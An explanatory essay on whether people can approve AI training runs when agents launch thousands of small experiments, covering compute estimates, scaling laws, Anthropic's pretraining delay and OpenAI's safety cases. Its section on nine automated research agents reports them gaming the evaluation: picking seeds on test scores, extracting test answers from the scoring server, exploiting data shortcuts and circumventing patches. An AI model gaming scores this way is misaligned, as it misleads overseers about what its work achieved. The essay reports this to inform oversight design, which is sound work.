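# Human approval of training runs when AI agents launch thousands of small experiments

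## How frontier models are trained and what an automated researcher does

Human approval of training runs means having people decide whether an AI developer should start an expensive piece of training. A training run is one continuous job that changes a model's weights, the numbers inside a neural network that determine how it responds to an input. It can last five minutes or several months. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind start only a few runs that last months, and each uses so many computers that it could hardly begin without a senior person's agreement. They also start a great many short runs. Until recently, researchers launched most of these themselves, but AI agents now launch many of them. These agents are language models that can write code, run it and act on the output without a person at each step.

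### From a small test to a finished model

Developers train a frontier model, one at or near the limit of what any developer can build, in two broad stages. The first and usually the larger is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text and other data, and the training software corrects the weights a little after each batch of predictions. Post-training is all later training of that model. It includes fine-tuning, a shorter run on a smaller and more selective dataset that adapts the model to a task or style. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Throughout training, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at one moment. Engineers can use a checkpoint to resume after a crash, test the model or start a new run from that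 point.

The two-stage picture is a simplification. In *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), the research group Epoch AI tried to list every task in AI research. It decided against sorting the tasks by training stage, partly because some, such as writing experiment code, recur at every stage, and partly because real training is much messier than "pretraining, then post-training".

A developer's training recipe is the code, data, settings and reward signals it uses to train its main models, and much of the research at these companies goes into improving it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes this work as a long chain in which researchers design an improvement, write tests to judge it, build the infrastructure to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and put the successful ideas into a core training run. A failure at any step can hold up the rest.

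Suppose a researcher suspects that the web pages in the pretraining data include too many near-copies of one another, and writes a stricter filter to remove them. Because a full training run can fill a data centre for months, the researcher first trains two very small models, identical except that one gets the filtered data, and compares how well each predicts text that neither was trained on. This is an ablation, an experiment that changes or removes one part of a recipe to see what that part contributes. If the filter helps, the researcher often follows with a sweep, a batch of runs that differ only in the value of one or more settings. Here, the setting is how alike two pages must be before the filter drops one.

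Small tests can mislead. A model that trains for five minutes uses little of the data and rarely trains on the same page twice, whereas a large run may repeat a popular page hundreds of times, so the filter could matter much more at full size than the first test suggests. Other ideas help only small models. The team therefore repeats the comparison on progressively larger models and drops the idea if the benefit fades. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who was among OpenAI's founding employees, expects agents to do the same. Kahn (2026), in *‘The Karpathy Loop’*, quotes him as saying that a swarm of agents will tune small models and "promote the most promising ideas to increasingly larger scales", with people contributing "(optionally)" at the edges.

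If the benefit survives, the team adds the filter to the main recipe. This step, called adoption, applies a finding about small models to later large ones. The next pretraining run uses the filtered data along with every other change adopted since the last run. Post-training then builds on the resulting weights, and the finished model goes to customers and to the company's own researchers, who may use it to look for the next improvement. By then the filter's effect is spread throughout the weights, and the only way to remove it is to train again without the filter.

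Some ideas can reach users without a new pretraining run. For example, developers can train an existing model further with a better reward signal for reinforcement learning or a better dataset for fine-tuning.

### Measuring the size of a run

The usual measure of a run's size is its compute, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP: single additions or multiplications of two numbers. For language models there is a well-known rule of thumb:

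C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of weights the model uses for each token (a token is a word or a fragment of one), and D is the number of tokens it trains on. The factor of six comes from roughly two operations per weight to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the weights. A model that uses a trillion weights per token and trains on 50 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10¹² × 5 × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

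One can reach the same quantity from the hardware side, by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they run and by the operations each performs per second. An Nvidia H100, for some years the standard training chip, manages perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second in practice, about 40% of its rated speed. The runs that carry an idea from first test to finished model might then look like this:

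| Run | Chips | Duration | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First toy test | 1 | 5 minutes | about 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| Ablation on a small model | 64 | 1 day | about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| Late test on a mid-sized model | 2,000 | 1 week | about 5 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Frontier pretraining | 100,000 | 100 days | about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP |

These are illustrative round numbers, and with newer chips and larger clusters the biggest runs of 2026 may well exceed the last row. One frontier run uses as much compute as roughly three billion of the five-minute tests. Ten thousand of those tests together use about half as much compute as the one-day ablation in the second row.

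Physical compute leaves out how good the methods are. Two developers can spend the same number of operations and end up with models of very different ability, because one has the better recipe. Effective compute corrects for this:

E = C × A

C is again the physical training compute, and A is the efficiency of the methods relative to a fixed baseline recipe, for which A = 1. Suppose the baseline recipe needs 10²⁶ FLOP to reach a certain score, and with the new filter it needs only 8 × 10²⁵. Then A = 10²⁶ / (8 × 10²⁵) = 1.25. If a developer adopts the filter and still uses 10²⁶ FLOP of physical compute, then E = A × C = 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the model is as good as one the baseline recipe would produce with 25% more physical compute.

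C can be calculated from records, but A has to be estimated, and the estimate depends on the score chosen and the size of the models compared. E is not a measure of ability. Some forecasters have extrapolated effective compute years ahead, to the point where they expect AI to automate AI research. Epoch AI objects that such inputs are rough proxies, and that any estimate of how much compute would match the best human researchers relies on intuition.

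### The experiment loop

An automated researcher is an AI agent that chooses and runs experiments in a loop. It proposes a change to the training setup, edits the code, starts a training run and reads a score when the run ends. If the score has improved, the agent keeps the edit and builds on it. Otherwise, it discards the edit and tries something else.

A minimal version of an automated researcher runs on one graphics chip. *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026) divides the job among three files. The first prepares the data and computes the score, and the agent must not change it. The second contains the model and the training code, and the agent may change anything in it, including the architecture, the batch size and the optimiser (the rule that turns errors into corrections of the weights). The third is a page of plain-language instructions and is the only file the person edits. Each run lasts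 five minutes, so the agent completes about twelve an hour, or about a hundred in a night, and leaves a log for the person to read in the morning.

The score is validation bits per byte, the average number of bits the model uses to encode each byte of text outside its training data. A lower score is better. The score does not depend on how the model splits text into tokens, so the agent can compare different designs fairly. Putting the scoring code off limits is sensible because the agent could otherwise improve its score by changing the calculation.

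Karpathy points out that, because each run is fixed at five minutes, the loop finds the best model for one particular chip in that time, and its results are not comparable with those from other hardware. A developer with three months and a hundred thousand chips needs a model suited to those resources. This is why developers run tests at increasing scale. The loop on its own produces candidates for the recipe, which a person or another system still has to check.

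Automated search for better training methods is older than language-model agents. Kahn reports that critics said Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, a family of techniques that Google, Microsoft and others have used for years. AutoML systems tend to pick their changes at random or by evolutionary algorithms, while an agent can read research papers, form a hypothesis and write whatever code it requires. This difference matters a lot for human approval. Someone who starts an automated researcher knows the goal, the files it may edit and the time limit, but learns what it tried only afterwards, whereas every setting in a conventional sweep is known beforehand.

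The loop is harder to run inside a frontier developer, where the codebase is orders of magnitude longer than the 630 lines of Karpathy's training code. Several agents may also work at the same time. A campaign is a set of experiments that one or more agents run towards one stated goal, and it can contain thousands of training runs.

### Which parts of the work agents do

Running experiments is one part of AI research among several. Epoch AI divides the whole into six phases, and those into more than sixty tasks:

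1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where resources go.
2. Design the research ideas and the engineering specifications.
3. Build the code and the datasets.
4. Run the training and the tests, look after the hardware, and serve models to users.
5. Analyse experiments, models and outside work.
6. Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

Epoch AI rates each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the whole task with little or no human involvement. The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgement, and it calls them quite subjective.

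OpenAI sorted the output of its own coding agents by this scheme. In January 2026 the largest category was research and infrastructure code, which belongs to the building phase. By August the volume had grown in every category, notably in technical help and monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the output. OpenAI says that its staff still choose what to research and which findings are worth following up, and that people also make the decisions to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

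So agents contribute most to building and running experiments, while people still make most of the decisions. Agents' success also varies by task within each phase. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports later OpenAI estimates that agents succeed without human help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time when writing the code that serves models to users.

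AI agents are taking over design faster than planning. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff in interviews credited people with the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, the company's coding agent, had helped generate key pretraining insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. The staff also complained about the agents' research judgement. At Anthropic, according to The Rundown AI, the company's model Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" here means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervised. This is close to level 4 on Epoch AI's scale, where the person still approves the output. Anthropic weights the tasks by human working time and relies partly on Claude's own ratings, so the direction of the change is more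 trustworthy than the exact figure.

OpenAI's finding about planning is also somewhat suspect, because it is based on token counts and a decision takes very few tokens. An agent can write ten thousand lines of code to carry out a choice that fits in one sentence. The experiment loop also contains a great many tiny choices that barely register in token counts. Each time an agent keeps one edit and discards another, it settles what to continue, a question Epoch AI classifies as deciding.

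An agent working on the duplicate filter might try forty versions, discard thirty-nine and give a researcher the remaining one with a favourable graph. The researcher makes a real decision about that version, but the agent has already decided against the other thirty-nine and chosen to work on duplicates rather than something else. Months later, an executive considers whether to start the next pretraining run, which has a budget, a date and a recipe containing the filter and perhaps several hundred other changes with a similar history. The executive can approve or reject the run, but if people decide only on the large runs, it is unclear how much of the recipe they have decided.

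## Human approval of one large pretraining run

An executive's decision to allow a pretraining run counts as prior approval only if four conditions hold. The company must have named that executive as the decider, so that someone answers for the result. The executive must also decide before the run starts, have enough information to judge it, and be able to refuse it. Approval is a formality if the company has already promised customers a launch date that nobody at the meeting can change.

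Several procedures resemble prior approval but lack one of these conditions. Notification tells a government about a planned run, but the developer can start it whatever the government replies. A risk assessment estimates what harm a model could do and how likely that harm is, but someone still needs the power to act on the estimate. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises on this ground a proposed framework that would make developers submit models to CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, for evaluation before release. CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if the evaluation overran its deadline.

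A review after training can find problems, and approval of release can keep a model from customers, but both happen after the weights exist, when a thief can copy them and the company's staff may already be using the model. A model can also do damage before anyone outside the company has access to it, and approval of release comes too late to prevent that. *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (eWeek, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced tighter controls on its research systems in August 2026, after an unreleased model had accessed external systems during the company's cyber testing.

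### Why a large run suits approval

A developer starts few runs of this size, so senior people have time to review each one closely. The review also costs very little compared with the run. Running 100,000 chips for 100 days takes 240 million chip-hours, which would cost $480 million at an illustrative $2 per chip-hour. If twenty senior people each spent two full working weeks on the review, at $500 an hour, they would add $800,000, or less than 0.2%.

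The review also need not delay the run, because reviewers can work during the months engineers spend preparing the data, testing the training recipe and reserving the hardware. A team can't easily start such a run in secret, because every other team would notice that its own chips were no longer available. A company can also enforce the approval requirement in the software that assigns chips to jobs, so that no job above a set size starts without a recorded approval.

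A long run also gives the person approving it more than one chance to refuse. Because the training software saves checkpoints, an executive can approve the first fifth of a run, have testers examine the model at that point, and then decide about the rest. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, compares company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The report lists commitments by developers to say when they will test models, including during training, and to halt development if worrying abilities appear before the safeguards are ready. These are stopping rules, which let training continue until someone finds a reason to end it, whereas prior approval requires someone to agree before training starts.

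### What an approver can know beforehand

Much of the technical evidence comes from scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to runs of different sizes, that relates training compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Lower loss is better. A common form is:

L(C) = L₀ + k × C^(−b)

C is the training compute. L₀ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because text is partly unpredictable. The team estimates L₀, k and b from small runs.

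Suppose three test runs of 10²², 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOP end with losses of 2.20, 2.05 and 1.95. These fit a curve with L₀ = 1.70 and b = 0.15, on which each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the remaining gap above 1.70. The frontier run uses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is 30,000 times the smallest test, so the gap should shrink from 0.50 to 0.50 × 30,000^(−0.15) ≈ 0.11, for a forecast loss of about 1.81. The three tests together use less than 0.4% of the frontier run's compute.

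The method works for large runs. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes an accurate forecast of the model's final loss, based on runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of its compute. OpenAI made this forecast shortly after the large run began, so it tested the method but came too late to inform the decision to start. A forecast made before the run can inform that decision and also give engineers a curve to compare with the actual loss during training. A large departure from the curve is a reason to stop and look for a fault.

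The curve applies only to the recipe used in the test runs. If the team later adopts a new data filter or architecture, it has to repeat at least some of the tests. Even then, the forecast can be wrong if the effect of the change depends on scale.

The bigger problem is that an approver seldom cares about loss for its own sake. The approver wants to know whether the model will be able to break into computer systems, or whether it will conceal its mistakes, and can't tell either from a loss of 1.81. Particular abilities can rise abruptly while loss falls smoothly. For example, if a task requires twenty correct steps in a row, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time (0.8²⁰ ≈ 0.01). At 95% per step it succeeds about 36% of the time, and at 98% about 67%. A team that tested only the weaker models might reasonably conclude that the task was out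 of reach.

Trends can even reverse as models grow. The GPT-4 report includes a fairly accurate forecast of the model's success on a set of programming problems. But it also describes a test on which earlier models had done worse as they grew larger. The test requires a model to judge whether a bet was sensible given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. GPT-4 did very well on it, so extrapolating from the smaller models would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

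Post-training adds to the uncertainty because much of what a finished model can do depends on reinforcement learning that the developer may not have designed when pretraining starts. Even late in development, a developer can be unsure what its model can do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reports preliminary evidence that Astra, then an upcoming model, "may meet" the company's Critical threshold for cyber ability.

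An approver can be much more certain about the developer than about the model. Before a run starts, someone can check how well the company protects its weights, what is in the training data and whether the monitoring works. Anthropic's recent decision to hold back a run was based on factors like these.

### Anthropic's delayed run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presents the delay as one of several voluntary steps towards laws he would like to see. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces the central paragraph, where Amodei writes that Anthropic would require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we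 had" for its next generation of models. Alignment here means how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend.

The main purpose was to gain time to improve both. Amodei says that no incident or credible concern about one prompted the decision.

Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch report at length, describes what Anthropic is doing during the delay. The company moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running finished models) to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is looking for and fixing vulnerabilities, setting up highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, and replacing outside software with its own. It is also cleaning its pretraining data and its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks.

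Some of this is fully effective only if it happens before pretraining. Bad data affects weights throughout the model, and the model is worth stealing as soon as it has a good checkpoint. Withholding the finished model would not solve either problem.

The decision stopped one large run, but the smaller experiments that inform it continued. Amodei says in a footnote that this smaller-scale research will let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, is less impressed, and cites modelling by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

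Anthropic will decide again in January whether to start training. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then.

Commenters on StanislavKrym's post discussed whether the refusal was real. Archimedes wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would now use its chips for post-training, as it would have done anyway. Jacob Young replied that after such a public statement, a sham would invite a whistleblower. RogerDearnaley pointed to the transfer of researchers as a sacrifice Anthropic didn't have to make. The transfer is better evidence than the whistleblower argument because it takes people away from making models more capable, but outsiders can't tell from it how Anthropic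 is using its chips.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors do not seem to have objected. Anthropic's shares, which had been listed eleven days earlier, closed up 15.9% on the day of the announcement.

The decision does well on two of the four conditions, timing and refusal, because a run due in November did not start then. It's harder to say who decided and on what evidence. The paragraph announcing the delay identifies the decision-makers only as "we" and describes the standard only as higher than before.

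### Vetoes at OpenAI

As the previous section noted, OpenAI says that people at the company decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system, but this doesn't specify which people or what they have to see first. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, gives a partial answer for reinforcement learning, though not for pretraining. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive argument about risk, backed by evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration and says it is still working on a framework.

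The journalist Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, sets out the procedure. The training team writes a safety case that covers three matters:

- how training will discourage bad behaviour, including checks of the data and repairs to environments in which a model could score well by cheating;
- how the sandbox, the sealed-off computing environment in which the model acts, will contain it;
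- how monitors will catch misbehaviour during the run.

A different team member then writes a dissent report, with any holes they find in the argument and their own estimate of the risk. The training team has to respond before the case goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The run can go ahead only if all of them agree.

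An approved run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority safety alert within a set time. If someone discovers a new security hole that undermines the safety case, OpenAI plans to pause every affected run. The senior leader in charge of a run is accountable for its safety case, and OpenAI counts this in performance reviews.

As written, this is full prior approval. Identifiable people decide on the basis of evidence, there is an organised search for counter-evidence, and the deciders can refuse. OpenAI was still putting the process into practice when it published the guidelines. It probably chose reinforcement learning because the immediate danger lies there. A model in reinforcement learning may run code and use tools, so it can do harm during training, whereas a model in pretraining only predicts data. But before reinforcement learning begins, someone has already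 approved, on some other basis, the pretraining run that produced the weights.

In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026), also writing for the AI Futures Project, doubts that safety cases are a reliable basis for approval. He discusses schemes in which a company may deploy a model only if outside auditors find its safety case convincing. He argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Reviewers would fall back on unprincipled judgements, under heavy pressure to let work continue, and companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval".

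The objection is at least as strong before training, when there is no finished model to examine. It applies most to claims about how a model will behave, and less to claims about the sandbox or the alert system, because an engineer can test those systems by trying to break them. Someone with veto power who can't judge the model's intentions can still refuse a run because the sandbox is insecure.

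### Government power to block a run

So far, the people who decide whether to approve a run all work for the company that wants the model. Amodei proposes to change this by law. As Lifland quotes him, companies should have to complete a risk assessment covering alignment, monitoring and security each time they begin training a new frontier model, and again each time they begin internal deployment (use by their own staff). He also proposes that the government be able to block commercial releases, internal training and internal deployment that present an unacceptable risk to the public.

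This goes further than Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* from June 2026, which asks for a government power to "block or deter" the deployment of models that could well cause a catastrophe. By November, Amodei had extended the proposal to training.

A power to block training runs is weaker than a requirement of approval. Officials who can only block a run must act in time to stop it, so an understaffed agency will let most runs through by default. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar point about CAISI, whose control over releases would depend on its capacity to keep up with them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes requiring approval within a single national project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. Congress would give a board of technical experts binding authority to approve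 or disapprove key decisions, particularly the training of new models. The project would also have to make an affirmative safety case before moving to each new stage.

Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process so that officials do not make arbitrary or secret judgement calls. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment. He still supports the power because he thinks companies are worse placed to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

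ABC News quotes Amodei as wanting to block the training or deployment of models that "reach certain capability thresholds" without matching improvements in safety and security. But nobody knows for certain before pretraining which thresholds a model will reach, so officials would have to act on a forecast or wait for a checkpoint they could test.

Perplexity can be forecast, however, because it is calculated from the loss. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants developers to show that their safeguards are adequate at each of a series of agreed thresholds, and proposes perplexity as one way to tell when a model has reached one. Perplexity equals e^L when the loss, L, uses natural logarithms, so the forecast loss of 1.81 corresponds to a perplexity of about 6.1. An official could compare that figure with a limit before the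 run began. The comparison would give little indication of whether the model could break into a bank's systems, which is presumably why OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests. OpenAI has not said where the thresholds should lie.

### What outsiders can see

The companies publish more about their rules than about their decisions. OpenAI has published its guidelines for reinforcement learning and its Frontier Governance Framework. OpenAI (2026) introduced the framework in May to explain how its practices fit laws in California and the European Union. The company says there that its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond what the law requires. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides its safeguards into those for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The main heading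 under research is the containment of models in sandboxes.

In Bu's account, OpenAI shows the safety cases behind a particular approval to internal oversight bodies, such as its Safety and Security Committee, and gives auditors enough access to check them. The public is supposed to receive the findings of investigations into serious incidents after the investigations end. Anthropic has announced the length and purpose of its delay, but it gave no test that an outsider could use in January to tell whether the company had met its own standard.

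A record of refusals would be especially useful. If the veto-holders at a company have approved forty runs and refused none, the proposals may all have been good, or the veto-holders may never have felt free to say no. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the proposals. Amodei's plan to place independent evaluators inside each company, with roughly the access of an employee, would let them review the proposals. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

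## Why people cannot approve every small run

The usual argument against requiring prior approval for every training run, however small, is that agents propose runs faster than people can read the proposals. Reviewers who hurried to keep up would exercise little judgement, and their approval would become a formality. If they took their time instead, the agents would have to wait, which would remove most of the benefit of automating the work.

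The argument that people cannot approve every small run is strong when an agent chooses five-minute tests one after another. It gets weaker as runs get longer, and parts of it have less evidence behind them than its popularity suggests.

### The number of proposals

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents' total running time was below people's total working time. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the ratio to 24.8 hours of agent time for each eight-hour human day, spread across parallel agents and their subagents. The ratio measures running time, so hours spent on dead ends count as much as hours that lead to discoveries.

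Spending has grown too. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of agent time a day at the prices customers pay, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. In November, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) put the heaviest use at up to $23,000 a day.

The number of experiments per active experimenter also reached its highest level in August since OpenAI began counting in January 2025. The company says that use of its coding agent grew over the same period, but so did its available compute, by a significant amount. Researchers with more compute would have run more experiments anyway, so the agents don't explain all of the increase. Whatever the cause, a person who reviews the proposals has more of them to read from each researcher.

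One agent running Karpathy's five-minute loop completes 288 runs a day, so just four agents on four chips complete more than a thousand. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each proposal, about enough to read a short code change, the agent's reason for it and the last few results, a thousand proposals take about 167 hours to review, or a full working day for 21 people.

The cost looks very different from the review of a large pretraining run, which came to less than 0.2% of the price of the run. At the same illustrative rates of $2 per chip-hour and $500 per hour of a senior person's time, a ten-minute review costs about $83:

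| Run | Cost of compute | Cost of a ten-minute review, relative to the run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 chip for 5 minutes | $0.17 | 500 times as much |
| 64 chips for 1 day | about $3,100 | about 3% |
| 2,000 chips for 1 week | about $670,000 | about 0.01% |

The supply of chips also limits the number of longer runs. A research cluster of 10,000 chips can run 156 of the one-day ablations at a time. Reading that many proposals takes 26 person-hours a day, so a large developer would need three or four reviewers, which it could easily afford. If the same cluster ran only five-minute tests, it would complete 2.88 million a day, and reviewing them would take 60,000 people.

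People can therefore keep up with many of the longer runs, but not with the shortest ones. Reading each proposal may also take more than ten minutes, because agents write a lot of code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and that Claude wrote most of it. Anthropic thinks this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but reviewers have to read the extra code either way. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

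### Nine agents and one research problem

In April 2026, Anthropic published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an unusually detailed account of one campaign. Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents, all running Claude Opus 4.6, the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. The problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak and strong models had only about half a billion and four billion weights, so each fine-tuning run took less than two hours.

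In the main task, a model had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. The weak model labelled the training examples, making many mistakes, and the strong model learned from those labels. The team scored each method by the "performance gap recovered":

PGR = (S − W) / (T − W)

S is the strong model's accuracy after training with the method, W is the weak teacher's accuracy, and T is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. For example, if W is 60%, T is 80% and S is 75%, then PGR = (75 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 15 / 20 = 0.75.

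Each agent worked in its own sandbox and decided for itself when to analyse data, write code or train a model. The agents posted findings to a shared forum and exchanged code. They did not have the answers to the test questions, but they could submit predictions any number of times to a separate server, which returned a score.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best score was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days. They worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

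The comparison somewhat favors the agents, since the two researchers were tuning known methods and the agents were free to invent new ones. The agents could also score as many attempts as they liked, so they could select methods that happened to suit the test questions. Wen and colleagues therefore tried two of the methods on mathematics and coding problems. The best one worked on both, while the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried one of the top methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.0, with Anthropic's production training systems. The method improved the score by half a point, which was too little to distinguish from noise.

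The agents cheated in four ways:

- They found shortcuts in the data. In the mathematics problems, for instance, the most frequent answer was often the right one, so an agent could do well without using the weak teacher at all.
- They trained many copies of a model from different random starting points, kept the one that scored best on the test, and used it to train the next generation.
- They extracted test answers from the scoring server by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up.
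- They wrote and ran tests on the coding solutions to find out which were correct, which again bypassed the teacher.

The researchers had predicted none of this. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ways around the patches. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten in hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and cheated in the same ways.

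Approving each run would probably not have stopped the cheating. A proposal to train a model from several random starting points looks ordinary, and one of the agents' best methods used sixteen. Extracting answers from the server required no new training run, so there would have been nothing to approve. The researchers could recognise the trick only after seeing what the agents did with their scores.

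An approver who judged proposals by how promising they looked might also have rejected some of the best work, because the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

People still chose the problem, the models, the data and the score, and they gave each agent a different, loosely described starting direction. A second team of nine agents without these directions soon converged on a few ideas and made slower progress. Anthropic later described setting directions as the only meaningful human role, but that understates the work of the people who kept repairing the scoring and who checked the results on new data.

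In 800 agent-hours, agents could complete 400 two-hour runs, even if each agent ran only one at a time. Reading 400 proposals at ten minutes each would take about 67 hours, which is most of a working week for two people. The earlier human attempt also required two people. Reviewing every run would have taken roughly as much human time as doing the research by hand, though with a much better result.

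### What a hurried approval is worth

A person who approves a thousand runs in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. The best evidence on how well such approvals work comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which for much of its history asked the user for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving.

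Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. That rate alone doesn't show that users are careless, because most of the commands are safe and a careful reader would approve them too. But many users have stopped reading the requests altogether. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have at some point either used that mode or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, the typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer.

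Anthropic also tested this directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Only 143 (13.6%) refused the command. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after fifty or more requests.

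These results come from a company explaining why it was about to replace manual approval with an automated check. The testers also worked in an artificial environment where their own code wasn't at risk. A researcher who will be held responsible for a ruined experiment may read more carefully. But the planted commands were clearly dangerous, and harmful training runs are often harder to recognize. A reward signal that teaches a model to hide its mistakes can look much like one that teaches it to be brief. If someone misses a command to delete files after fifty requests, they are unlikely to notice such a signal after five hundred.

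In the same data, users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, thirteen times the rate at which users of the same product refuse individual requests. Part of the difference may be that plans are more often wrong, or that users reject a plan just to add a detail. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people will approve anything an agent shows them. A plan arrives before the work starts, covers enough to be worth reading, and doesn't come up every few minutes.

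Even a reviewer with plenty of time may be a poor judge of which experiment will work. Anthropic examined 129 moments when one of its researchers, working with Claude, took a step that sent the investigation off course. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each to suggest the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged the suggestion better 51% of the time for Anthropic's best model in November 2025 and 64% of the time for its best model in April 2026. Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the person had chosen badly, so the figures do not show that Claude generally has better judgement than its researchers, but they do make it harder to assume that a person's opinion on the next small experiment is worth waiting for.

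A reviewer can also refuse a run without predicting its result, for example because it uses private data or trains a model to break into computers. This depends more on the reviewer's attention than on their research instinct, and by the fifty-first request the reviewer is no longer attentive.

### What waiting costs

An agent that runs five-minute experiments around the clock completes 288 a day. Suppose a person working an eight-hour day must approve each run, and each approval takes ten minutes. Each run then takes fifteen minutes in total, so the agent completes 32 a day, or 11% of 288. If each approval takes an hour, the agent completes about seven. This is presumably why Karpathy's instructions tell the agent never to pause to ask a person whether to continue.

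For longer runs, the delay is relatively small. An hour's wait for approval adds about 4% to the duration of a one-day ablation and less than 1% to that of a week-long test.

In everyday coding, the measured loss of output from interruptions is also fairly modest. At business customers that adopted Claude Code's automated check, people who use it complete about 25% more pull requests (proposed changes to a shared codebase) than people who approve actions by hand, though some of that difference may come from the kind of user who switches. Manual approval therefore preserves most of the output when someone is already at the keyboard, but much more is lost overnight, when nobody is there to answer.

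People at OpenAI already intervene often in their agents' work. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to identify these tasks and counted only those whose outcome it could establish. According to The Rundown AI, OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, found that agents finished 46% of the tasks delegated to them that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen adds that they did so without human help.

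A person could therefore be involved in much of this work without undoing the benefit of the agents, and in many cases the work succeeds because of that involvement. But stepping in every few hours differs from approving runs in advance. People usually step in after the agent has begun, often because something has gone wrong, and by then the agent may have started and finished dozens of runs. A failed task can involve just as many runs.

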